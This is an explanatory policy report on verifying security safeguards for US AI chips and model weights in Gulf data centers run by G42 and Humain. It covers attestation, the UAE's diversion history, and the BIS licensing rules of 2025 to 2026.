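# Verifying Chip and Weight Safeguards in Overseas Data Centers

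## What outsiders want to confirm about chips and weights held abroad

Verifying chip and weight safeguards means finding out, from outside a data center, whether its operators are keeping their promises about the AI hardware and models inside. American chip sales to the Gulf have made this a practical problem. US officials authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, on condition that both meet security and reporting requirements, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The first Nvidia shipments had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). The US government, the chip maker and any AI developer whose models run on those chips don't operate the data centers, but they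 all have a stake in what happens there.

### Machines and files

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. A server is a computer that holds several of these chips, eight in Nvidia's HGX B300 design, along with ordinary processors, memory and network links. A data center is a building full of racks, the steel cabinets that hold servers and supply them with power, cooling and cabling. Humain's cloud business is to receive about 6,000 GPUs in B300 systems starting in the last quarter of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, that is about 750 servers.

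An outsider can tell one chip from another by its serial number, which appears on labels and in shipping records, or, for advanced chips, by a cryptographic key unique to the device. The chip can use this key to sign a message proving which device sent it, a process called attestation. Since a forger may be able to reproduce a serial number, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and a signed reply from a powered-on chip as confirmation. However, anyone who extracted the key could make another device pass for the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies this as the main security worry about remote location checks.

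Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in one or more files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer. Someone who counts servers every month will eventually notice a stolen one, but counting files won't reveal that weights were copied, because the original stays in place. The copy is identical to the original and has no serial number. It can also be copied any number of times, so stolen weights, unlike a stolen server, can be in many places at once.

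### The regulator and the parties

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters need a licence for some goods and destinations, and breaching any conditions BIS puts in it violates the EAR. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns data centers in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that US controls can apply to a chip throughout its life, including its use, storage, resale and disposal.

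Safeguards for weights have a weaker legal basis than those for chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control for the weights of certain advanced closed models, those whose developers keep the weights private, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. BIS never enforced the framework and removed most of it in November 2026, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that places its weights in a foreign data center therefore probably has to rely on its contract with the operator and any security requirements BIS attaches to the chips.

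Several parties are involved between the chip factory and the end user. Nvidia, which makes the chips in most of these deals, sells some directly and others through distributors, resellers, and server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. The exporter is whichever company ships the hardware abroad. The host is the company or state on whose territory and premises the hardware sits. The operator runs the data center day to day. A tenant is a customer who uses the computing power, often from another country. A model developer may be a tenant or may supply weights for others to run.

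G42 shows how closely these roles can be linked. According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), it is the UAE's state-backed national AI champion, and its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Its division Core42 runs its cloud business. Both G42 and Core42 are approved entities, which may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a July 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register, requires the two firms to become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep that status.

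In Saudi Arabia, the roles are more divided. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign fund, owns 51% of Humain, and the state-controlled oil company Saudi Aramco owns 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain and DataVolt are developing a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, that DataVolt will own and operate. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts there and expects to install Nvidia equipment and serve its own customers around the world, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. If the plan goes ahead, an outsider with a question about one chip at Oxagon may need answers from a developer, an operator, a tenant and the tenant's customer.

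### Verification, monitoring, assurance and trust

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether somebody has violated export controls. Scher and Thiergart, who write about future AI treaties, define it more loosely as any process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Their definition includes weak checks that Avellar and Grunewald's, taken literally, would exclude. In practice, Avellar and Grunewald also accept checks that only make cheating more expensive, and their list includes document checks that they rate as easy for a moderately resourced adversary to defeat.

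Verification is easily confused with monitoring, assurance and trust. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information, such as regular reports or camera footage. It becomes verification only when somebody checks a particular claim against that information. Assurance is what the party under obligation offers as a reason to believe it. The National reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, describes a "regulated technology environment" with physical safeguards against diversion (the movement of chips to an unauthorised place, user or use) and logical controls on access. His description is assurance because it comes from the company that has to have the safeguards, though they may be excellent. Trust means acting on a promise without independent evidence.

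No scheme removes the need for trust. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their mechanisms depend to some degree on the exporter or chip owner, who could supply false documents. But American law already gives a bare promise limited weight. Under the EAR, an exporter "knows" of a violation if it was aware of a high probability of one, and Morgan Lewis warns that a customer's signed statement may not outweigh other warning signs. It therefore matters who produced each piece of evidence and whether they could have made it up.

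### Five claims

The promises about a foreign data center come down to five claims that an outsider might want to confirm:

1. The chips are where they should be.
2. The chips are under the declared party's control.
3. Only permitted people use the chips.
4. The chips do only permitted work.
5. Nobody has copied the weights.

Claim 1 is about objects, claims 2 and 3 are about people and companies, and claims 4 and 5 are about information, namely what the machines computed and where a file went.

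Confirming location requires a list of the chips that belong at the site and evidence that they are there. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up past shipments and do not give the current stock. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs either. Even without a good list, an inspector can notice that a hall is far too small for the number of chips on paper. Evidence that the chips are present can come from a visit, a video tour or a signal from the chip. A visit confirms their location only for that day, so confirming it for the months between visits requires seals, cameras or repeated signals.

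Control of a data center can change without any chips being moved. Aramco's purchase of its stake in Humain changed the company's ownership, and G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority interest to an American company, according to EnterpriseAM. Such changes matter legally because BIS waives the licence for advanced chips in the UAE only when the final recipient and all end users are approved. Outsiders can check who has control through company registers, records of the companies' real owners, leases, and the list of people with administrator rights on the machines. A company can pass the first three checks and fail the last if an outside contractor holds the passwords.

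It is harder to see who uses the chips, because a user can be anywhere. Law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center, typically by renting it. BIS used to advise that selling computing power fell outside the EAR, since the seller ships nothing to the user. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if they know that it gives significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

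If the data center takes on such customers only later, its owner or operator needs the licence, under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The evidence therefore consists of the identities of the tenant, the tenant's customers, and the owners of those customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters must now obtain enough information about the data center's checks on its customers, including any Chinese ownership or control. If the data center cannot or will not supply it, BIS will presume that the exporter knew. The duty extends to customers from unrestricted countries that train models on behalf of Chinese companies, an arrangement that login records alone would not reveal.

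Two customers with clean papers can still do very different work, and the rule itself turns on the difference. BIS exempts computing power that a restricted company uses exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for shoppers and viewers, provided that somebody files a report. For a Chinese retailer above the threshold, legality can depend on which programs the chips run. One form of evidence is the customer's line of business, compared with its stated purpose. Another is an account of the work done, which Avellar and Grunewald would calculate as:

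operations = peak operations per second × share of peak in use × seconds of running × number of chips

A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations if they run at half their peak for thirty days. An auditor can compare that total with a legal limit or the customer's bill. But the total is the same whether the chips modelled proteins for a drug company or a weapons programme, and Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses may not need exceptional amounts of computing. To learn the purpose, someone has to inspect the code and data, which tenants have commercial reasons to hide.

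The claim about weights is that no one has copied them out of the data center. A search could disprove this by finding a copy, but finding none proves little, since a copy could be on a drive in another city. Scher and Thiergart instead propose security strong enough to keep weights inside a data center, along with close monitoring of the building. This would provide evidence of who had access to the file, what left over the network, and which drives left the building. The value of that evidence depends on whether the monitoring covers every way the weights could get out.

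### Three adversaries

The strength of this evidence depends on who is trying to defeat it. Avellar and Grunewald consider well-resourced entities with links to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers whose business is reselling. For hardware already in a foreign data center, it is more useful to sort adversaries by what they control. A smuggler controls the goods temporarily and wants to move them elsewhere. A corrupt insider abuses legitimate access to the site or its systems. A host state controls the territory, the police, the courts and, in the Gulf, often the company as well.

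Take a visit on which an inspector reads serial numbers off the servers. It exposes a smuggler who has sold the machines and left an empty room. It may not expose one who has prepared for the visit. US prosecutors allege, in a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald recount, that three men affiliated with Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and staged non-working replica servers, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the real ones. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. A signed reply from a running chip would probably have exposed the replicas. That same reply is useless against a corrupt engineer who opens an account for a barred customer on genuine chips in their proper rack. (The categories overlap: one of the three accused was a Super Micro executive and another a senior employee.)

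The outsider wants access records to go straight to a separate team, so that the engineer cannot edit them. If the log reaches the company's compliance office within seconds and the office compares it with the list of approved customers, the engineer is caught unless someone there helps him. This safeguard can fail if the country's government orders the company to give its security service an account and keep it secret. The compliance office is then under the same order as the engineer, and the log sent to the outsider can omit the entry.

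A host state has less power over evidence collected outside its borders. Servers abroad could, for example, time the chips' signed replies. Because a reply cannot travel faster than light, a chip secretly sent to a distant ally would struggle to answer quickly enough. This check can miss an ordinary smuggler, though, because it works only once chips are running and connected. If a smuggler diverts crates on the way to the data center, the servers get no replies, which for a while looks the same as a slow installation.

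Even against the state, the timing is reliable only if the chips' keys stay secret. Scher and Thiergart, who assume well-resourced state opponents, think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on such signals. Avellar and Grunewald put the method in their highest class of effectiveness, for mechanisms that every type of adversary they consider, including entities with state links, would find difficult to evade. They say the ratings are their own judgment, not based on empirical testing.

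## Diversion, and the UAE's record as a transshipment hub

Smugglers have a longer history in the UAE than the other adversaries. Since at least the 1990s, traders in Dubai have passed controlled goods to buyers the original sellers could not legally supply. The relevance of that history to a data center in Abu Dhabi depends first on what counts as diversion.

### What counts as diversion

Diversion is the movement of an exported item to a place, user or use without the authorisation the law requires. Suppose an American company ships a server to a firm in Dubai. If the firm sells it to a buyer in Oman, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. It is lawful if BIS has licensed it or if a server of that kind needs no licence for Oman. If the server only changes ships in Dubai on its way to a declared buyer in Kenya, that is transshipment, which is routine at large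 ports. Either becomes diversion if the server goes on, usually under a false declaration, to a place that requires a licence nobody holds. Diversion can also happen within one country. If the Dubai firm sells the server to an unapproved company in the same city, the EAR treat the sale as an in-country transfer, which may need its own licence.

Remote use is harder to classify, because when a company in Shanghai rents time on a chip in Abu Dhabi, the chip neither moves nor changes owner. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for such use above its threshold. Data centers that were already serving restricted customers at that scale have 90 days from 19 November to obtain one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also maintains that an older rule always covered chips in a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more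 than half of the total computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS wants companies that read the older rule more narrowly to disclose their violations.

BIS's new rule refers to "diversion to" a forbidden data center use, which can happen even while the chip stays in place. Moving a chip and misusing it in place are worth distinguishing, because a check that catches one can miss the other. In all the historical cases below, physical goods moved.

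### Dubai and the Khan network

The best-known case involved A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who built his country's uranium enrichment plant and then sold the technology abroad. Enrichment uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. Khan's partner in Dubai was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whose family company dealt in computers. Malaysian police questioned Tahir and reported what they learned in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which is available from Iran Watch.

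Tahir told them that Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir arranged for an Iranian company's ship to carry the containers from Dubai to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams, and the cash arrived in two briefcases at an apartment Khan used on his visits.

The Libyan order was larger. Between December 2002 and August 2003 a Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, made 14 types of aluminium component and shipped them in four consignments to a Dubai company, Aryash Trading. In October 2003 authorities in the Italian port of Taranto searched the ship BBC China and confiscated five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai to Libya. The containers held thousands of the Malaysian parts.

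The factory's paperwork would not have revealed the scheme. The aluminium was not a controlled material, and the staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian nuclear officials who saw photographs of the seized parts could not confirm that they were centrifuge parts. The police found delivery notes for the shipment to Dubai but none for Libya, so an auditor checking the factory's exports could have traced the parts only as far as a Dubai address.

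Much of this account rests on Tahir's word, and the Malaysian police had an interest in clearing a Malaysian company. But the seizure at Taranto doesn't depend on his testimony. President Bush publicly called Tahir's company a front for the Khan network, according to *Nukes ‘R’ Us* by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-profit that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons. In April 2004 the UAE central bank froze the company's accounts, and the bank's governor said that a committee including Dubai's public prosecutor had made significant progress in its investigation, according to Arab News (2004).

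The US government then shifted its attention from the traders to the countries they worked in. In February 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a new category, "Destinations of Diversion Concern", in *Country Group C* (2007). Exporters to these countries could expect to file more licence applications and face more refusals and end-use checks. The criteria included a large volume of transit trade, inadequate export controls and a demonstrated inability to control diversion. BIS named no country, but Dubai's port traffic and the Khan affair made the UAE an obvious candidate.

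Later that year the UAE adopted an export control law, Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, which gave the government powers over the export and re-export of sensitive goods. BIS never put the new group into effect. The timing suggests that the threat worked, although adopting the law did not guarantee that customs officers would enforce it.

### Goods for Iran and Russia

The evidence since then comes largely from the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and people that exporters may not send American goods to without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from several departments adds a name by majority vote when it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the party has acted, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the government doesn't have to prove its case in court first.

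Iran appears repeatedly in the UAE's diversion record. BIS listed four Emirati persons for obtaining American goods for an already listed party and for Mahan Air, an Iranian airline under a US export ban, according to FreightWaves' *BIS adds 12 to Entity List*. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian buyers joined the Iranian ones. That December, BIS listed companies from six countries, including the UAE, for reasons that included aiding Russia's military and supplying Iran, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

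Three rules in 2024 added seven more parties in the UAE, according to the same firm's notices for April, July and October. BIS's reasons across those rules included transshipping controlled goods through the UAE to Iran, shipping American goods to Russia, and giving evasive answers during end-use checks, though not every reason applied to an Emirati firm. BIS added four more parties in the UAE in March 2025.

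The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (September 2025) listed HAS General Trading for exporting and trying to export controlled American goods to Iran and Russia through the UAE, in "apparent violation" of US law. It also listed Smart Mail Services, which the bureau described as a facilitator of an Iranian's illicit transshipment network. The bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (October 2025) listed Royal Impact Trading for diverting American goods to Iran, including items from a control category for chemical manufacturing equipment.

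These listings show that American officials still find diversion through the UAE, eighteen years after the Emirati law, but not that the UAE is unusually bad. Of the 61 new entries in the two rules of autumn 2025, 42 are in China, 12 are in Turkey (a NATO member), and 3 are in the UAE. The counts also depend on where BIS looks. It keeps an export control officer in the UAE to check on shipments, so it probably catches firms there that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

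### AI chips

In October 2023 the US government extended its chip licensing rules to countries with a heightened risk of diversion to China. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, a legal analysis on JD Supra, uses the UAE as its example. The rule rested on a judgment about risk, not on a published case of chips being diverted through the UAE.

Most of the cases with public details ran through Southeast Asia. In November 2025 federal authorities arrested four men over an alleged network that sent Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to Fortune (2025). The servers in the Super Micro indictment allegedly went to a Bangkok company called OBON, which bought about $2.5 billion worth of them, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. The non-profit C4ADS found $13.4 million of Nvidia chips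 routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in trade records from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

None of these routes involves the UAE. The claim that smugglers use it for AI chips has had thinner support. Reuters reported early in 2025, citing one unnamed source, that organised smuggling to China had been traced to the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore, which is much weaker evidence than an indictment with dates and serial numbers.

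BIS seems to have drawn a similar distinction. In November 2026 it imposed new licence requirements on countries with an unacceptable risk of chip diversion, naming Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). It did not name the UAE, although chips for unapproved Emirati buyers still need a licence.

A clean record on chips is limited evidence because there has been little time for diversion to occur. The United States and the UAE reached their chip agreement only in May 2025, and the first approval after it, for Microsoft, came later that year, according to Semafor's *Microsoft ships Nvidia chips to UAE after US approval* (2025). Investigators also discover many diversions years later, if at all.

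There is no agreed figure for how common chip diversion is worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who put it at "less than one half of one percent" in recent court cases and added that tens of millions of GPUs are in service in approved countries. Engadget, citing Bloomberg, reports that US officials believe China has smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted chips. Both claims could be true, since 115,000 is half a percent of 23 million. At that rate, 175 of the 35,000 chips that the US first authorised for G42 would be diverted, or about 22 servers. This would be a small loss for the operator, but the servers would still be useful to a Chinese laboratory.

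### BIS's new assessment and its critics

By July 2026 BIS was describing the UAE very differently. In the Federal Register rule that let approved Emirati companies receive chips without a licence, it called the country "a regional leader in its implementation of a strategic trade control system". It said its officer there works closely with the Emirati authorities to keep illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's new status and its well-connected ports and airports. BIS therefore still regards the networks as a problem, but credits the UAE with helping to contain them.

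BIS did not support this in the rule with figures, such as the number of Emirati prosecutions, seizures or blocked shipments, that would let a reader compare 2026 with 2007. Most of its stated reasons concern the alliance: the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. These may be good reasons to favour the UAE, but they are not evidence that its customs service catches smugglers. According to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, the UAE is also the only member of its new country group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier states coordinate their control lists.

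The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the change "advances decades of deep and dependable U.A.E.-U.S. cooperation", according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. His statement is about the relationship and has little to do with diversion. The Emirati case on diversion rests on the government's actions: the accounts frozen in 2004, the 2007 law, and the cooperation with the American officer that BIS describes.

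Critics in Congress have questioned the motive for the decision. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. Shortly before President Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. At a House hearing in July, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, suggested that the chip deal could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, replied that he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives, and called the agreement one of the administration's most significant achievements. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

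If Kamlager-Dove is right, BIS's praise would be weaker evidence, because officials would have had a reason to offer it whatever they knew, but that wouldn't show that Emirati controls are bad. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, addressed the safeguards more directly. He told the Journal that the UAE had been a great partner on Iran, but that this did not necessarily show it could keep a data center secure.

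### From the record to the data centers

The argument that the UAE's history makes its data centers risky depends on three claims: Emirati firms have often diverted controlled goods, the conditions that allowed this still exist, and those conditions would also let chips be diverted from a state-backed data center.

The Taranto seizure and two decades of American listings support the claim about past diversion well, though the details of individual cases are open to dispute.

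The evidence is mixed on whether the conditions persist. Dubai is still a hub close to Iran and has a great many trading companies. BIS's 2025 listings are evidence that some of them still divert goods. However, the UAE now has a law that did not exist in Khan's time, and an American officer is posted there. Without figures from either government, outsiders can't tell whether diversion has become rarer or only harder to detect.

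The weakest step in the argument is the one from trading firms to data centers. Companies like HAS General Trading seem, from BIS's descriptions, to be small traders. Such a firm can hold goods for a few days, pass them on, and close if the United States lists it. G42 can't do the same because it is a large company controlled by one of the most powerful men in the country, and it would be risking its access to American chips for the proceeds of a few servers. Its hardware is also awkward to steal. One of Nvidia's liquid-cooled Blackwell racks holds 72 GPUs, weighs more than a tonne, and needs plumbing and a large power supply wherever it is installed. Microsoft and other American companies also operate in the UAE, and a scandal would embarrass them.

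However, some of this reassurance depends on the company's size and fame, which have not always been reliable signs. Aperia Cloud Services in Singapore was an official Nvidia cloud partner. It bought 22 Dell servers that reportedly turned up with a Chinese company in Shanghai, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. How they got there is unclear, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. OBON presented itself as a builder of AI infrastructure, but US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data center space its purchases required. An actual building with a power supply is therefore better evidence than a company's description of itself, and in the UAE outsiders can at least see the buildings.

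Some of the hardware is easier to move. Manufacturers sell eight-GPU servers with ordinary air cooling, and people transport them by plane. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers, declared as ordinary electronic goods, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The risk of diversion is greatest before installation, while the servers are still in crates with freight companies or in warehouses. At that stage a G42 order passes through the same ports as everyone else's, so the history of Dubai's traders is directly relevant.

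The UAE's history of transshipment is nearly useless for predicting what the Emirati state would do. In its 2007 notice on destinations of diversion concern, BIS had in mind countries whose traders divert goods that the authorities fail to stop, and one criterion was that the government was not directly involved. At G42 the owner and the authorities overlap, so the worry is that the state itself might want a Chinese company to have computing power, or want a copy of somebody's model. Dubai's smuggling is no evidence either way, because the smugglers moved goods for money and the state could do either of these things without moving a server.

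Shipping documents that end in Dubai are weak evidence by themselves, as the Malaysian factory's were. An unfamiliar intermediary between the exporter and the data center, or a consignment that sits in a warehouse for weeks, is a reason to ask questions. The most useful check on diversion would compare the serial numbers of chips that left the factory with those of chips that start up in the racks, soon enough for investigators to look for any that are missing.

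## Security conditions on AI chip exports to G42 and Humain

Factory serial numbers can be checked against the servers in the racks only if the operator reports what it has installed. An operator might report this because US law requires it, because it has promised to, or because its government has agreed with the US government that it will. All three kinds of obligation exist in the Gulf, and what an outsider can do about a breach depends on the kind of obligation.

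### Conditions, pledges and agreements

An export licence is permission from BIS for an exporter to send certain goods to a certain recipient for a stated purpose. Under every licence, the goods may automatically go only to the stated end users for the stated end use, and nobody may re-export them without the authorisation the EAR require. BIS used to print both limits on licences as conditions, but generally stopped in December 2014 because they repeated the regulations, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

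A licence condition is an extra duty that BIS writes into a licence. BIS might, for example, require a recipient to report its stock of chips every quarter or to turn away certain customers. Conditions can also restrict transfers between already approved end users, according to the licensing provisions on BIS's website.

BIS issues the licence to the applicant, usually the exporter, so a foreign recipient may never deal with BIS directly. The exporter must send the conditions in writing to the parties they apply to (BIS, *Correction to Revision of Licensee's Responsibility To Communicate License Conditions*, 2004). A company in Abu Dhabi that breaks a condition after receiving this notice can't plausibly claim ignorance.

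Punishing the company is harder, since American officials cannot simply search a building in Abu Dhabi, but they can cut off its supply. Under the *Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can suspend or revoke a licence even if nobody has broken a rule, for instance because American foreign policy has changed. It can also add the company to the Entity List. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS went further and threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export status. All these measures affect future trade and do not recover chips that are already installed.

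A company does not face these penalties for breaking its own pledge. If G42 promised to log every user and then stopped, it would not violate the EAR unless BIS had made logging a licence condition. It might breach a contract with a customer or embarrass its American partners. G42 would also decide what counts as keeping the promise and who may check.

Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, said the UAE had signed an "intergovernmental assurance agreement" that led to the design of G42's secure computing environment, The National reported. Such an agreement binds the states that sign it, so if G42 ignored it, Washington would have to complain to the Emirati government, whose national security adviser controls G42. However, a government can promise things that a company can't, such as not ordering the operator to hand over a customer's data.

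### The 2025 approvals

The Commerce Department announced its approvals for G42 and Humain in November 2025. It capped each company at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. This presumably allows a different mix of chips with the same total performance. If so, an inspector who counted more than 35,000 chips would not necessarily have found a violation.

The Commerce Department said that BIS would monitor compliance with the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open. The department did not set out the requirements in its announcement, so it is unclear what the companies must report, how often or to whom. It is also unclear whether the security requirements cover remote customers and model weights or only the hardware.

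US export licensing records are usually confidential, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. But in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of chip approvals for Chinese companies. The records included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though it remained unclear how many the companies had received. Mast could presumably publish the Gulf records too, but a list of quantities and recipients would not reveal the security conditions.

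BIS has been more open about what it expects of Chinese chip buyers than about what it expected of G42. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets criteria for licensing certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access.

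Without the text of the conditions, outsiders can't check whether a company is complying with its licence. If a journalist learned that a loading dock in Abu Dhabi had no cameras, only the department and the parties that have seen the conditions could tell whether this was a breach or whether BIS had never asked for cameras. A model developer considering the site could ask G42 for a copy of the conditions, and a refusal would be a reason for caution.

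Some of the text could reasonably stay secret. Knowing where the cameras are and how guards check badges would help a thief, and companies have a legitimate interest in hiding their purchase plans from competitors. But knowing that G42 reports its inventory twice a year or that an outside auditor visits would help a thief very little.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

In February 2026, G42 announced an "assurance framework" for advanced American chips, connected with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on the AI supply chain. The framework is a set of additions that G42 "intends" to build on top of its Regulated Technology Environment, a secure computing environment that it describes mostly in the present tense.

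| Safeguard | Status in G42's announcement | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and logical access controls | Part of the environment | A site visit and a current list of administrators |
| Staff screening | Part of the environment | Screening records compared with the list of people who have access |
| Continuous monitoring and logging | Part of the environment | Logs that G42 cannot edit before an outsider sees them |
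| Separation of regulated chips from other systems | Part of the environment | An attempt to reach them from an unregulated system |
| A continuous overview of where the chips are, who controls them and who uses them | Planned | Access for BIS or another outsider to the underlying data |
| Checks on the chips' location | Planned | Signed replies that servers outside G42's control have timed |
| Cryptographic tracking of computing use | Planned | A technical specification and an independent test |

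The only evidence for the safeguards that G42 describes as existing is still its own account. In February, months before news of the first Nvidia shipments, G42 probably had little experience of running the environment with the chips it was meant for. The safeguards may not have been fully in place even by July, when Al Kaissi told the Aspen Security Forum, "We are still going to implement what we designed", according to The National. But he was replying to people who expected G42 to relax its security after the UAE's change of status, so he may only have meant that G42 would keep the safeguards.

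Al Kaissi calls the environment a "gold standard" and attributes the phrase to the US State Department. G42 says it designed the environment under the guidance of both governments, and Al Kaissi adds that Microsoft influenced it too. Their involvement makes a serious design more likely, but it doesn't verify that the doors lock or that the logs are complete.

G42 also says that its controls are aligned with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Organisations select the controls that suit the risk they face, so two data centers could both claim alignment while using very different ones. An auditor's report listing the controls G42 chose, the tests run on them and any failures would be much stronger evidence.

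The plan for cryptographic tracking is the most ambitious and the hardest to interpret. G42 wants "secure token-level tracking" of the work its chips do. If "token" means a short piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, the system would measure how much customers used a model, and an auditor could compare the total with their bills. If it means a computer security credential that proves permission, the system would record which jobs were allowed to run. Neither system would reveal that a permitted customer was working for somebody else.

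The announcement does not mention model weights. Access controls and separate networks would make theft harder, but G42 does not offer to show developers that nobody has copied their models.

### The 2024 rule for trusted data centers

BIS once had public requirements for a similar situation. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved to receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Eligibility criteria are strict, and the permitted goods vary by company (Holland & Knight, 2024). BIS can withdraw the status, as it did for three companies in China in December 2024.

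In 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which required approved data centers to keep inventory records, send BIS semi-annual reports and accept reviews. These duties work best together. For example, if an operator reports 900 servers at the end of June and 1,000 at the end of December, but exporters' filings record 150 deliveries in between, 50 servers are unaccounted for. The operator may have scrapped, moved or sold them, and BIS would know to ask what happened.

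The reviews mattered because a dishonest operator could simply report 1,050. Reviewers could compare the inventory with the racks and request signed replies from some of the chips. But if a smuggler removed a server in July, the loss might not show up in a report until December, and by then the server could be running in another country.

The inventory also would not show what a tenant was working on or whether anyone had copied weights. But the duties would be public, so a member of Congress could ask whether BIS had received last autumn's report, and a developer could ask an operator for the inventory it had sent to the U.S. government.

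The November 2026 rule abolished the authorisation, according to Holland & Knight. By then BIS had given companies in the UAE another way to receive chips without a licence.

### The July 2026 rule

Until July 2026, exports of advanced chips to the UAE needed a licence because the UAE was in country group D:4, which covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The EAR required a licence for the most advanced AI chips worldwide, but BIS was enforcing this only for certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies based in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The UAE was also in D:3, which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

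BIS removed the UAE from both groups and added it to Country Group A:5 on 10 July, according to the rule in the Federal Register. A:5 contains America's closest export control partners. Exporters can use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to send these countries many sensitive goods, including some military items, without an individual licence, subject to conditions and record-keeping.

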